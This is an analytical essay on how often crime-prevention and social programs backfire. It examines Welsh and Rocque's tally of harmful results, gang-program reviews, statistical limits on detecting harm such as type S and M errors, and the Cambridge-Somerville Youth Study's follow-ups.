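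Harm was concentrated in the first four rows. Scared Straight and boot camps try to frighten or discipline people. The other two types deal with domestic violence, either through court-ordered treatment for offenders or through a second responder team that visits the household after the police have dealt with a call. Of the 76 effect sizes for these four types, 10 were harmful and 6 beneficial. Of the remaining 569, 12 were harmful (2%) and 226 beneficial (40%). Grouping programs after seeing the results can easily produce a pattern like this, though the meta-analyses that Farrington and Welsh used had already singled out Scared Straight and boot camps. Those meta-analyses rated programs for violent partners effective, but only one of the 11 results for court-mandated programs in this table was beneficial.

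A zero in the last column is stronger evidence that harm is rare when it is based on more results. If the true rate of harmful results for noncustodial employment programs were one in ten, a set of ten results would still include no harmful ones about 35% of the time. At the same rate, the 57 results for cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to notice and change the thinking behind their behavior, would include no harmful ones only about 0.2% of the time.

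#### The 22 harmful results

Welsh and Rocque classified only three of the 22 harmful results as coming from randomized experiments. Two were tests of Scared Straight, in New Jersey and Michigan, and the third tested an anti-bullying program in Texas. In the other 19 studies, researchers compared participants with nonparticipants but did not assign people to the two groups at random. If a court sends its most troubled defendants to a drug court and puts the rest on ordinary probation, the drug court group may reoffend more even if the program helps them.

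The same weakness can also make programs look beneficial when they aren't. Stevenson reports that drug courts' effects on reoffending are small and not statistically significant in randomized trials, and cites a review that found considerably smaller effects in the more rigorous evaluations. Yet nearly half of the 154 drug court results in Welsh and Rocque's table were significantly beneficial. Differences in design are probably one reason why 36% of all their results were beneficial, compared with 24% in the survey restricted to randomized trials. Rossi's stainless steel law predicts a gap in this direction.

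Fifteen of the 22 studies were unpublished dissertations or government reports, so a search of only journals and books would have found the other seven. This supports a complaint by the criminologist Joan McCord, whose work prompted the tally, that harmful results often go unreported. It doesn't show that journals suppress harmful results more than other disappointing ones, because Welsh and Rocque don't report how many of the other 552 studies were unpublished.

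The studies ranged from a Minnesota drug court study with 32 participants to an Illinois study of drug treatment in prison with 8,399. A statistically significant estimate from a study as small as the Minnesota one is likely to be too high, as with the early successes that later shrank. Farrington and Welsh's survey required at least 100 participants, which is a sensible way to exclude weak studies. But this rule also excluded two of the three randomized trials with harmful results, the Scared Straight trials, which had 82 and 60 participants.

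Welsh and Rocque distinguish between a harmful result and a harmful program. They obtained 20 of the 22 original reports, and ten of those found null or positive effects on other outcomes. They also accept that when a type of program has only a few harmful results among many, those few might be due to sampling error. That applies much more to anti-bullying programs, with one harmful result out of 82, than to Scared Straight, with two out of seven.

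Of the 22 studies, 17 concerned adults, which is surprising because the best-known cases of backfire involve young people. Two of those cases are missing from the count, the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study and the Adolescent Transitions Program, which worked with teenagers in groups. None of the 15 reviews had included them, and Welsh and Rocque thought it unwise to add them afterwards. They were right, since adding famous failures by hand would have inflated the rate. But the 22 studies are only the harmful results from one set of reviews, so they aren't a complete list for criminology.

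### Gang programs

The rate for gang programs, 8 in 41 (about 20%), is nearly six times Welsh and Rocque's 3.4%. Whether that shows gang programs are exceptionally dangerous depends on where the eight results came from.

Three of them came from trials of a single model, Irving Spergel's comprehensive community-wide program. If those trials share a fault, in the program or in how researchers evaluated it, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. One of the others probably came from a statistical error, according to Rubenson, Galbraith and Huey, and without it the count falls to seven in 41, or 17%. Another report gave no details of how the program was carried out.

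Rubenson, Galbraith and Huey then examined four of the eight evaluations closely, including a trial of the Spergel model. They chose the four to illustrate three kinds of problem: poor implementation, a mistaken theory of how people change, and outcome measures that didn't capture what had happened. Poor implementation or a mistaken theory can cause real harm, but when the measures are inadequate, a program may appear harmful without having harmed participants. They present their explanations as hypotheses, so the eight results can't be clearly separated into real and apparent harm.

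*When Helping Hurts?* (Rubenson, Galbraith and colleagues, 2021) tested statistically whether features of the programs or of the research methods predicted adverse results across 41 controlled evaluations. The only feature that did was the use of police officers to deliver the program. It couldn't establish whether the officers made participants behave worse or simply caught more of their offenses.

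Closer supervision can make a program appear to increase crime when it has no effect on offending. Suppose 40 of 100 participants and 40 of 100 controls commit an offense. The police catch half of the offenders in the control group but three-quarters of those in the program, because officers see participants every week and know where they live. Official records will then show 30 offenders among participants and 20 among controls, so the program appears to have raised offending by half. Confidential interviews with both groups could help show whether a program increased offending or only detection, provided participants and controls were equally honest.

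The same thing may have happened with second responder programs. A visit from a police team could encourage a victim to report the next assault, and a study that relied on police reports would count her report as evidence that the program had failed.

Rubenson and colleagues had only about eight adverse results to explain, so their analysis had little power to detect causes other than police. Group size, staff training or something else could matter without the analysis detecting it. The result for police could also be due to chance, because the researchers tested several predictors.

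*Psychosocial Interventions Preventing Gang Related Crime Among Young People* (2025) summarises several other reviews of gang programs, which reached quite different totals. One, based on a search in January 2006, concluded that comprehensive programs had no statistically significant effect on gang-related crime or antisocial behavior. Another, based on a search up to 2011, included 38 studies of ways to control street gangs. Only three had control groups, and none of those found a significant effect. A third, based on a search up to August 2014, found six prevention programs, one of which had significant effects.

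One review of gang programs found no significant results in three controlled studies, while another found eight adverse results in 41. Newer research can't explain the difference, because at least five of the eight adverse evaluations had appeared by 2006, including all three Spergel trials. The reviewers must have used different rules about which programs and comparisons to accept. Depending on which review they read, people would have thought either that there was no evidence of harm from gang programs or that one in five did harm.

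### Health effects of social policies

Courtin and colleagues judged that 77% of the 451 health estimates came from samples too small to detect an effect on health. Of the remaining 104 or so, 49% showed a significant improvement, 44% showed no effect, and 7%, or about seven estimates, showed a significant worsening.

Nearly half is a much higher success rate than in either crime tally, partly because Courtin and colleagues counted only estimates with adequate power. Excluding small samples tends to raise the shares showing benefit and harm and lower the share showing no effect. If Welsh and Rocque had also excluded underpowered studies, their 3.4% share for harm might have been higher. So the gap between 7% and 3.4% doesn't show that social policies damage health more often than crime programs increase crime.

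The researchers also rated the risk of bias in the 61 publications on the 38 experiments. It was low in 17, moderate in 11 and high in 33. Even a randomized experiment can end in an unfair comparison, for instance if sicker members of one group drop out of the survey.

Income support and health insurance were the most promising policies, according to Columbia Public Health's *Social Policies Might Improve Health And Economic Well-Being*. The few harmful effects came mainly from time-limited welfare-to-work programs, which push people on benefits towards jobs and stop their payments after a set period.

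Few of these cases count as backfire in the strict sense. Welfare-to-work programs aim to raise employment and reduce reliance on benefits, so any illness they cause is a side effect. Because health was often not the main target of these policies, the health tally is useful to anyone worried about unintended consequences, but it can't measure how often policies defeat their own purpose.

### Why the shares differ

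One set of results can yield very different rates of harm, depending on what is counted. In Welsh and Rocque's data, 3.4% of effect sizes and 3.8% of studies (about 1 in 26) showed harm. But eight of the 15 types of program (53%) had at least one harmful result, and three (20%) had more harmful results than beneficial ones: boot camps, second responder programs and Scared Straight. A headline about "programs that have caused harm" could accurately use the 53%, but a city about to fund another program of a familiar type will learn most from the results for that type.

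The 7% is also a share of estimates, so it doesn't measure how many experiments found harm. The 38 social experiments produced about 12 health estimates each, and estimates from the same people tend to move together. Someone who becomes depressed, for example, may also report worse general health and more days in bed. The share would be 7% whether all seven harmful estimates came from one experiment or from seven different ones.

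CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, rates crime programs by the evidence for them. According to its *Youth Gangs*, the label "Negative Effects" means that a program will not achieve its intended outcomes and "may result in harmful effects". Because this covers possible as well as demonstrated harm, the number of programs with the label would not be comparable with a count of significantly harmful results.

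The choice of outcome matters just as much. In a large housing experiment that Stevenson describes, families moved from high-poverty to low-poverty neighborhoods. Children who moved before they were 13 later earned more and were more likely to go to college. The move did not reduce arrests, and the researchers thought it had, if anything, slightly negative effects on older children. The experiment would probably count as a success in a tally of economic programs, but it would count as a null finding in a crime tally. In several trials, summer jobs for teenagers reduced involvement with the criminal justice system but did not raise average wages or employment afterwards.

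Studies that find harm often find benefits too. Welsh and Rocque mention a review of programs against alcohol and drug abuse that found 17 studies with harmful effects, many of which also had beneficial effects. Counting a study as harmful whenever any outcome got worse will therefore produce more findings of harm, and more false positives, than looking only at the main outcome.

Results for even a single outcome can conflict. Three years after a prevention program for disruptive boys in Montréal ended, participants' mothers reported more delinquency than mothers in the control group did, but teachers and the boys themselves did not. Longer follow-ups found no harm. Welsh and Rocque left the study out of their 22 because they used the latest results. A tally based on the first significant result would have included it.

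Benefits, like harms, can disappear with longer follow-up. A program of nurse visits to pregnant women and new mothers reduced delinquency among their children at 15, but the follow-up at 19 found no effect on boys. Longer follow-up can also reveal effects, as it did when McCord traced participants in the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study thirty years later and found harm.

Most evaluations of crime programs stop long before that, often after 6 or 12 months. In 1986, three criminologists recommended interviewing people several times over several years, running an experiment, and then interviewing them for several more years. Nobody in criminology had ever carried out such a study, according to the 2014 book chapter *Randomized Experiments in Criminology*. The existing tallies therefore mostly count short-run effects and are of little help in testing Forrester's claim about the long run.

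Whether a result counts as a benefit or a harm can also depend on which option researchers treat as the program. The row for custodial and noncustodial sentences compares prison with alternatives such as probation, and Welsh and Rocque treat the noncustodial sentence as the program. It did significantly better in 11 comparisons and significantly worse in two. Had they treated prison as the program, the 11 benefits would have counted as harms and the two harms as benefits, raising the total number of harmful results from 22 to 31, or from 3.4% to 4.8%. Prison can reasonably be treated as the control because many governments use it by default, or as the program because they use it in the hope of reducing crime.

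A related exclusion may have lowered the count. Welsh and Rocque left out a review of formal processing of juvenile offenders in the justice system, because the reviewed experiments usually treated it as the control condition and described it too briefly. They also mention a study of young people in Montréal in which more intensive juvenile court intervention was associated with more crime later. If ordinary practice does harm, that harm would appear in a tally of new programs only as a benefit of the programs that replaced it.

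They also excluded ten reviews of measures aimed at places, such as city centers and housing estates, because McCord had looked only at programs for individuals. Their 3.4% figure therefore does not cover policing or street lighting.

Finally, the overall share of harmful results depends on which programs were popular when researchers ran the studies. MacKenzie and Farrington (2015) point out that American corrections shifted in the 1970s from rehabilitation towards surveillance, control and deterrence, and that many of the programs tested since then, such as boot camps, reflect this change. The four types of program with the worst records supplied 12% of Welsh and Rocque's effect sizes. If they had supplied half, and each type had kept the same rate of harmful results, about 7.6% of all results would have been harmful instead of 3.4%. The share would have been lower if researchers had tested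 few boot camps or Scared Straight programs.

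## Inferring true harm from the share of harmful findings

The share of studies that report significant harm can be far from the share of programs that do harm. Some harmless programs will look harmful by chance, and small studies will miss most of the programs that do slight or moderate harm. Welsh and Rocque nevertheless treat the 3.8% of studies that reported significant harm as the "base rate" of harm from crime prevention programs, and call it "a rather small risk", though not a trivial one.

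### Harmful results that chance would produce

When a program has no effect, a two-sided test at the 5% level will still show significant harm 2.5% of the time. If all 645 effects in Welsh and Rocque's tally were zero, about 16 would therefore look harmful. They found 22, and chance alone would produce at least that many about 9% of the time. That count is weak evidence that any of the programs did harm.

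This benchmark overstates how many harmful results chance would produce. If all the effects were zero, about 16 results would also look beneficial, but Welsh and Rocque found 232. Programs that clearly help almost never produce a significantly harmful result, so false alarms have to come from the other programs. If the 413 results that weren't significantly beneficial all came from programs that do nothing, chance would produce about 11 harmful results, and it would produce 22 or more well under 1% of the time. Some of the 22 are therefore probably due to real harm or to unfair comparisons, which are a risk because most of the studies behind them weren't randomized.

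The excess of harmful results is all in the four types of program with the worst records: Scared Straight, boot camps, second responder programs and court-mandated programs for domestic violence. Of their 76 results, 10 were harmful, compared with about two expected by chance. Of the other 569 results, 12 were harmful, compared with about 14 expected by chance.

Five of the 154 results for drug courts were harmful, and chance alone would produce about four if the courts had no effect. Welsh and Rocque think poor implementation "very likely" explains these five, because a review found that drug courts reduce reoffending by 12% on average. If the courts do help, chance should produce fewer than four harmful results, so poor implementation may have played a part. But five is close enough to four that chance could account for most of the five.

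### Harmful programs that studies would miss

The opposite error can be much larger. Measure effects in standard deviations, with benefits positive and harms negative. Suppose the true effects of programs follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation t, and every study has standard error s. The studies' estimates then also have mean m, but they vary more than the true effects do, with a standard deviation of √(t² + s²). A study reports significant harm when its estimate is below −1.96s, so the share of studies that do so is

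Φ((−1.96s − m) / √(t² + s²))

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

Suppose programs' true effects have a mean of m = 0.05 and a standard deviation of t = 0.10, and each study has a standard error of s = 0.12, which corresponds to about 140 people in each group. If half of the control group reoffends, an effect of 0.10 is about 5 percentage points. The formula gives a share of harmful findings of Φ(−0.285/0.156), or 3.4%, the same share of effect sizes that Welsh and Rocque found harmful. Yet Φ(−0.05/0.10), or 31%, of the programs would do some harm, and 7% would do harm larger than 0.10. Studies would detect only about one in ten of the harmful programs.

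These numbers are illustrative, not fitted to the data. They imply that only 12% of studies would find a significant benefit, whereas 36% of Welsh and Rocque's results showed one. The 31% also sounds worse than it is, because most of those programs do harm smaller than 0.10, and some do almost none.

Other assumptions can match both shares, but they disagree about how common harm is. The table keeps the standard error at 0.12 throughout.

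| Assumed true effects | Studies finding harm | Studies finding benefit | Programs that do harm | Programs that do harm larger than 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zero | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Normal, mean 0.05, standard deviation 0.10 | 3.4% | 12% | 31% | 7% |
| Normal, mean 0.16, standard deviation 0.18 | 3.4% | 36% | 19% | 7% |
| 60% do nothing, 37.6% help by 0.40, 2.4% harm by 0.34 | 3.4% | 36% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

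The last two rows would produce the same count of significant results. In one, nearly a fifth of programs do harm, much of it slight. In the other, harm is rare but severe, equivalent to about 17 more people in every hundred reoffending. Anyone who infers a rate of harm from such a count is therefore assuming something about the shape of the distribution, whether or not they say so.

### Exaggerated effects and wrong signs

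A harmful result is also weaker evidence about the program than it seems. In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) describe two errors that can affect a statistically significant result when the true effect isn't zero. A type S (sign) error occurs when the estimate points in the wrong direction, so a helpful program looks harmful or a harmful one looks helpful. A type M (magnitude) error occurs when the estimate is the wrong size. They measure type M error with the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect.

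Both errors depend on power. At 80% power, type S errors are extremely rare and significant estimates are on average only 12% too large. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%, and wrong signs below about 10%. Here are the results of applying their formulas to the hypothetical drug treatment trial, with 100 people in each group and 24% of controls testing positive.

| True fall in positive tests | Power | Significant results with the wrong sign | Exaggeration ratio |
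|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 18% | Under 1% | 2.4 |
| 3 points | 8% | 8% | 4.7 |
| 1 point | 5% | 31% | 14 |

If the program really cuts positive tests by one point, nearly a third of the statistically significant results will wrongly show a large increase.

A small p-value doesn't rule this out. Gelman and Carlin re-examine a study by Kanazawa, which used a survey of 2,972 people and reported that 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, against 48% for other parents. The p-value was 0.015. Earlier research had found that most influences on the sex ratio shift it by about one percentage point or less. If the true difference were one point, a significant result from a study like this would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would be about eight times too large on average. (Gelman and Carlin go too far when they add that a significant finding from this design is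 "very likely to be in the wrong direction". Even for a true difference of a tenth of a point, their own figure is 46%.)

Welsh and Rocque's 22 harmful studies each add one to the count, although the smallest had 32 participants and the largest had 8,399. In the smallest, a Minnesota drug court study, a difference in reoffending rates would have been significant only if it was at least 35 percentage points, assuming the groups were equal in size and about half of each would normally reoffend. In the largest, an Illinois study, a difference of about 2 points would have been enough.

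When most programs help a little, significantly harmful results are also more likely to have the wrong sign than significantly beneficial ones. In the illustration with a mean effect of 0.05, about one in eight programs with a significantly harmful result is actually beneficial, while about one in 40 with a significantly beneficial result is actually harmful. The estimated harm in the significantly harmful results averages 0.30, but the true harm among those programs averages only 0.09.

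Statisticians disagree about how to use these calculations. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, says he wouldn't typically use them himself because he doesn't want to summarize evidence by statistical significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, finds this surprising, since Gelman and Carlin's 2014 paper recommends the calculations both before and after a study, and this is a fair complaint about the paper. But a tally of harmful results does summarize evidence in this way, so the calculations help interpret it, and Gelman's objection is a reason to want something better than a tally.

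The calculations also depend largely on a guess about the true effect, made using information from outside the study. Gelman and Carlin recommend trying a range of plausible values. They warn that published estimates are often too high to use without adjustment, because journals prefer significant results.

### Biases in counting harm

These calculations assume fair comparisons and complete reporting. In practice, several biases affect the number of harmful results, and most probably make it too low.

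Publication bias is the most familiar distortion, and it can make harm look either rarer or more common than it is. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 trials find a benefit, 650 find nothing significant and 50 (5%) find harm. If researchers publish every benefit but only half of the other results, the share of published trials that find harm falls to 3.8%. If they publish every benefit and every harm but only half of the null findings, it rises to 7.4%. Stevenson cites an estimate that significant results are more than 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. If that applied equally to benefit and harm, published studies would make harm look more common than it is.

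If harmful results are especially likely to go unreported, as McCord believed, the share of harmful findings is biased downward. Welsh and Rocque's count is partly protected from this bias because it includes unpublished studies, which make up two-thirds of the harmful ones, but it can't include studies that nobody wrote up.

Selective reporting happens within studies. An evaluator who hopes a program works may accept a good result immediately but try another analysis or outcome after a bad one. In an anonymous survey of quantitative criminologists that Stevenson cites, 39% said they had changed an analysis after an earlier version wasn't significant, and 43% said they had failed to report null results. The survey wasn't about harm, but if evaluators mostly want programs to succeed, this flexibility will make some harmful results look null and some null results look beneficial.

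Stopping a trial early can bias the count of harmful findings in either direction. Welsh and Rocque mention that researchers can shut down an experiment when participants do worse than controls, which protects people but may leave no final report to count. If the researchers publish, they may overstate the harm, because they stopped when the results looked bad. If they test the data at five equally spaced points and stop at the first significant difference, they will report harm in about 7% of trials of a program that has no effect, instead of 2.5% with a single test.

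Trials miss some harms, including any that appear after the last follow-up, which can only lower the count of harmful findings. Stevenson also points out that an experiment is likely to be considered unethical if it makes people appreciably worse off. Policies that officials expect to hurt the people they affect will therefore rarely enter a randomized trial, so harm may be less common among the policies tested in trials than among policies in general.

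Poor comparison groups can make a program look more harmful or more helpful than it is, but in criminal justice they seem, on balance, to hide harm. *Does Research Design Affect Study Outcomes in Criminal Justice?* (2001) found that studies with weaker designs were more likely to favor the treatment and less likely to report that it did harm. Even strong nonrandomized studies had systematically different results from randomized ones. Since many of Welsh and Rocque's 574 studies weren't randomized, their count of harmful results may be too low, even if some of the 19 nonrandomized studies that found harm are wrong.

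Closer surveillance of participants has the opposite effect, because more of their offenses are detected. Nobody has measured these biases well enough to correct the 3.4% figure.

### Stevenson's argument from many null findings

Stevenson infers small effects from the number of null findings. This inference requires that the trials had at least 40% power to detect any effect large enough to matter to a policymaker. If they did, a success rate of 24% is too low for the programs to have generally worked.

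Her numbers do rule out the possibility that every program had an effect that its trial had a 40% chance of detecting. About 49 of the 122 trials would then have succeeded, and chance would almost never reduce that to the actual 29. But some programs could have an effect of that size while the rest do nothing. Trials of the first group would succeed 40% of the time and trials of the second 2.5% of the time, so an overall success rate of 24% would imply that about 57% of the programs have an effect. Even if her assumption about power is right, more than half of the programs could have had effects large enough to matter.

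The assumption is also too generous for small trials. A trial needs about 580 people in each group to have 40% power to detect a fall in reoffending from 50% to 45%. The survey included trials with as few as 100 people in total, and a trial of that size has 40% power only if the program cuts reoffending by about 17 points.

The estimate was in the desired direction in 77 of the 122 trials, or 63%. If every program had the same effect, measured with the same precision, that share would imply an effect of about a third of a standard error. Only about 5% of trials would then have found a significant benefit, but 24% did. Either the programs' effects differed a good deal, or selective reporting inflated the number of significant benefits.

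If the explanation is that the programs' effects differed, and those effects were normally distributed, the two shares imply that about 35% of the programs did some harm and that about 10 of the 122 trials found statistically significant harm. This is another illustration, and it treats trials of very different sizes as equally precise. But anyone with the 122 results could check the second figure by counting the trials that found significant harm.

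Stevenson may still be right that most of these programs had small effects. The null findings and the retests in which early successes shrank are both consistent with that. But counting how many findings were significant isn't enough to show it. Pooling the estimates in a meta-analysis would be a better test.

### What would narrow the range

Larger trials detect smaller harms, so they would clearly separate distributions whose results look identical in small trials. With 1,560 people in each group, the standard error would be about 0.036 instead of 0.12. Under the two normal distributions in the earlier table, 13% and 10% of trials would then find significant harm, compared with about 4% under the mixture where only 2.4% of programs do harm. But Stevenson notes that agencies often deliver a program less carefully as it expands, so a large trial may test a weaker version of the program.

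Before a trial starts, evaluators could also register which outcomes would count as harm, when they will measure them and what would make them stop early. They would use a two-sided test and publish whatever they find. This would make it harder to drop an inconvenient outcome or search the data for an alarming one. Registration only works if researchers keep to the plan, and Stevenson cites evidence that they often don't. Estimates are substantially larger when they deviate.

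The most direct evidence would come from meta-analyses that estimate both the average and the spread of true effects (t in the formula above). Estimates vary partly because programs differ and partly because of chance. The standard errors show how much variation chance should produce. If a set of estimates has a standard deviation of 0.156 and each has a standard error of 0.12, the spread of true effects is √(0.156² − 0.12²), or about 0.10.

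Estimating the spread reliably takes many studies. If the true spread is 0.10, an estimate based on 154 studies, the number for drug courts, would usually fall between about 0.07 and 0.13. An estimate based on only seven, the number for Scared Straight, could easily fall anywhere from zero to 0.21. Bias also makes estimates vary, because researchers choose their comparison groups in different ways. An analysis that mistakes this variation for differences between programs will overstate both the spread and the share of programs that do harm.

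Welsh and Rocque's tally doesn't estimate the spread of true effects, but much of the necessary data already exists because their results came from meta-analyses in the 15 reviews. The spread matters even when a type of program works on average. If the average benefit is 0.10 and the spread is 0.05, about 2% of programs of that type do harm, assuming a normal distribution. If the spread is 0.15, about 25% do.

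## The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, the first randomized trial in criminology, is the best-known evidence that a well-meant program can harm people. Its counselors befriended boys in two Massachusetts cities for years, and thirty years later those boys were doing worse than the control group on several measures. Welsh and Rocque left the study out of their count of harmful results, so it needs to be weighed separately.

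### Cabot's experiment

Richard Cabot, a physician and professor of social ethics at Harvard, thought that attempts to reform delinquents came too late and rarely worked. He was appalled by a study that found 80% of men from the Massachusetts Reformatory had reoffended 5 to 15 years later. He wanted to reach boys before they got into trouble with the law and give each a steady adult friend, an approach his staff called "directed friendship". *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022) describes an aim well beyond preventing crime, in which the staff wanted each boy to become a good citizen and took an interest in his family, his friends and how he coped with daily life. Judged by that aim, a program that left men sicker or in worse jobs backfired, though those harms were side effects if the only aim was to prevent delinquency.

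Schools, welfare agencies, churches and the police referred 1,953 boys from working-class districts. To avoid labeling participants as delinquents, the organizers took similar numbers of boys whom teachers rated "difficult" and "average". Psychologists rated the boys on 142 characteristics, including health, aggressiveness and home life, and sorted 650 of them into 325 matched pairs. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair would get a counselor. The staff made minor exceptions, matching eight boys after the program had begun and putting 40 brothers in the same group as the first sibling to enter the study.

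The program began in June 1939, less than a month after Cabot's death, when the boys were between 5 and 13. Counselors visited each family about twice a month, for an average of five years or a little more. According to McCord (1978), *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects*, they worked on family problems in about a third of cases and tutored more than half of the boys. Over 100 boys received medical or psychiatric attention, a quarter went to summer camps, and most came into contact with the Boy Scouts, the YMCA or similar groups. Boys in the control group only provided information about themselves.

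Wartime shortages forced the organizers to drop 72 boys from the program in 1942. They also dropped each boy's match, which left 253 in each group. This kept the groups similar on the characteristics used for matching, but the cut could still have biased the comparison. One reason for dropping a boy was that he didn't cooperate with his counselor, and nobody could know which controls would have been uncooperative. If uncooperative boys were more likely to get into trouble later, the cut removed some of the worst risks from the treated group but only average risks from the control group. That would make the program look better than it was, so it can't explain a finding of harm. Dropping boys for other reasons, such as how far away their families had moved, could have had a different effect.

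### The first three follow-ups

Edwin Powers, who had directed the study, and Helen Witmer checked court records in 1948, three years after the program ended. Joan and William McCord checked them again in 1956, when the men were between 22 and 30.

| Follow-up | Outcome | Treated | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | Boys who had appeared in court | 96 of 325 | 92 of 325 |
| 1948 | Offenses charged | 264 | 216 |
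| 1948 | Boys sent to juvenile institutions | 23 | 22 |
| 1948 | Boys sent to institutions for older offenders | 8 | 15 |
| 1956 | Men convicted of a serious crime | 107 of 253 | 95 of 253 |
| 1956 | Total convictions | 315 | 344 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and they aren't all in the same direction. The McCords also found no significant difference in alcoholism, which affected about 10% of the men.

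In the 1956 results, the share of men convicted of a serious crime was 4.7 percentage points higher in the treated group, with a 95% interval from about 4 points lower to 13 points higher. So five years of counseling almost certainly didn't produce the large reduction in crime that Cabot had hoped for, but it could have produced a substantial increase.

Joan McCord traced the men again in the 1970s. By 1976 she had records for 480 of the 506, whose average age was 45, and by 1979 she had records for 494. About two-thirds of the men also completed a questionnaire or gave an interview. According to Welsh and colleagues, treated men were significantly more likely than controls to:

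- commit at least two crimes, among men who had committed at least one;
- show symptoms of alcoholism;
- show signs of mental illness;
- have at least one stress-related disorder, especially high blood pressure or heart trouble;
- have an occupation with low prestige;
- find their work unsatisfying;
- die before the age of 35.

They did not do better on any outcome, according to Northeastern University's *Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study*, the project's own website.

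Yet many of the men remembered the program fondly. About two-thirds thought it had helped them, according to NZ Skeptics, a New Zealand society that promotes critical thinking. They may have been right that their counselors were kind and that some of the help, such as tutoring, was useful. But a man could not compare his life with the one he would have had without a counselor, so his gratitude is poor evidence of whether the program led him to drink less or commit fewer crimes.

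Northeastern University's *This researcher faced pushback* describes angry phone calls to McCord and people shouting at her in public over her findings. Reactions like these might make some evaluators prefer not to publish evidence that a program did harm.

### Deaths up to the age of 90

Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, followed the men for 72 years after the program ended. They confirmed that 446 had died and 42 were alive, but could not trace the other 18. They found no significant difference between the groups in the risk of death, age at death, death before 40, or death from unnatural causes such as accidents, suicide and substance abuse.

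This result weakens McCord's claim about early death. Welsh and colleagues counted deaths before 40 instead of 35, compared each man with his match, and had better death records. They found 18 deaths before 40 in the treated group and 14 in the control group. After they dropped pairs with a missing member, the relative risk was 1.15, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 2.43. The excess of early deaths McCord found probably depended on a handful of men, since it disappeared after these changes in method. It can't have worn off during the longer follow-up, because the youngest participants turned 40 in about 1974, a year before McCord began tracing the men, so every death before 40 had already happened.

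The new data leave open, however, whether the program affected how long the men lived. Treated men died at an estimated 1.18 times the rate of controls, with an interval from 0.98 to 1.41, which is compatible with almost no difference and with a death rate about 40% higher. A Northeastern University news article nevertheless reported that treated men "had lived just as long". The relative risk of having died by the end of 2017 was closer to 1, at 1.05, but it could not have exceeded about 1.12 even if every treated man had died, because 89% of the controls in the pairs that Welsh and colleagues analyzed had died.

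The 2019 follow-up did not measure crime, alcoholism, mental illness, stress-related disorders or work, so it does not affect McCord's other findings. The researchers have since begun to study offending over the men's whole lives.

### How strong is the evidence of harm?

All seven significant differences McCord found favored the controls. She examined many outcomes, so some would have differed significantly by chance, but those differences should favor the treated men about as often as the controls. If the program had no effect, she would have had to test about 280 outcomes to find seven significantly harmful results on average.

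But the seven results aren't independent evidence. A man who drinks heavily is more likely to lose a good job, dislike the one he finds next and develop high blood pressure. If chance had put a few more future alcoholics in the treated group, several outcomes would have looked worse together. The differences also weren't dramatic. McCord wrote in her 1981 paper *Consideration of Some Effects of a Counseling Program* that the two groups "differed subtly" and that treatment "may have had" damaging effects. People often retell the story less cautiously.

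In that paper, McCord tried to deal with the problem of multiple outcomes by combining them. She classified each man as having or not having an "undesirable outcome", such as a conviction for a serious crime or an early death, and compared the members of each pair. The treated men again did worse. A single combined measure leaves less room for chance findings, but she created this one after her earlier analysis had shown which outcomes were worse for the treated men, so the second result doesn't independently confirm the first.

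The result for crime has a further weakness, because it compares only men who had committed at least one offense. The coin toss made the full groups comparable, but not necessarily the offenders within them. Suppose 100 controls offend and 60 of them reoffend, and the program stops 20 boys who would have offended only once but affects no one else. The treated group then has 80 offenders, 60 of whom reoffend. The rate of repeat offending is 75% among treated offenders and 60% among control offenders, although the program prevented 20 crimes and caused none. This probably isn't what happened in Cambridge and Somerville, since the earlier follow-ups found slightly more offenders in the treated group. But the share of all 253 men who committed two or more crimes would be a fairer measure.

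The results for stress-related disorders and work also depend on what the men reported about themselves. About a third of the participants didn't respond, and those who did may not have been equally frank. A man who had spent years talking to a counselor about his problems might be more willing to mention them to a researcher.

#### What matching does

Matching reduced the risk that one group would start out worse off, but didn't remove it. The criminologist Denise Gottfredson examined 20 characteristics recorded at the start and found that 19 favored the control group, although the differences were small. The baseline figures that Welsh and colleagues published in 2019 are more mixed. Only the father was absent in 31% of treated boys' homes, compared with 23% of controls' homes, and 35% of treated boys' mothers worked outside the home, compared with 24% of controls' mothers. But 19% of controls'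 fathers were unemployed, compared with 8% of treated boys' fathers. Small disadvantages at the start could explain part of a subtle difference thirty years later.

Comparing each boy with his match can also make differences easier to detect, because it removes some of the variation between boys if matched boys tend to have similar lives. McCord didn't use the pairs in her 1978 analysis, and nobody knows why. Using them would have required her to drop both members of a pair if either was missing, and 26 men were missing by then, 12 treated and 14 control.

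The pairing would have made little difference to the precision of the mortality estimates. Both men were still alive in two of the 235 pairs in the 2019 analysis, compared with 1.6 expected if one man's survival were unrelated to his match's. There were no pairs in which both men died before 40, compared with about one expected by chance. Although the psychologists considered 142 characteristics when matching, the men in a pair were about as similar in how long they lived as men paired at random. They may have been more alike in their offending, since the psychologists also matched them on how likely they seemed to become delinquent.

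The study therefore gives good evidence that the program didn't help and much weaker evidence that it did harm. Farrington and Hawkins similarly suggested after the 2019 results that the earlier effects on mortality may have been rather weak, according to Welsh and colleagues' history.

### Why might the program have done harm?

McCord suggested several possible explanations for the harm. They also need to account for its timing, since nobody found significant harm three years after the program, or at eleven years, when the men were in their twenties.

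One possibility is that boys who had come to depend on a counselor during five years of visits coped badly when the program ended in 1945. But the loss should have hurt them most in the first few years, and the 1948 records show almost equal numbers of treated and control boys in court.

Raised expectations fit the timing better. A counselor who takes a boy on trips, tutors him and encourages his ambitions may lead him to expect a better life than a working-class man in Massachusetts was likely to get. The disappointment might show only in middle age, as drinking, stress or dissatisfaction with work. McCord found some support for this explanation, but it is hard to test with her outcomes. Treated men also had less prestigious jobs, which could have made them dissatisfied whatever they had expected.

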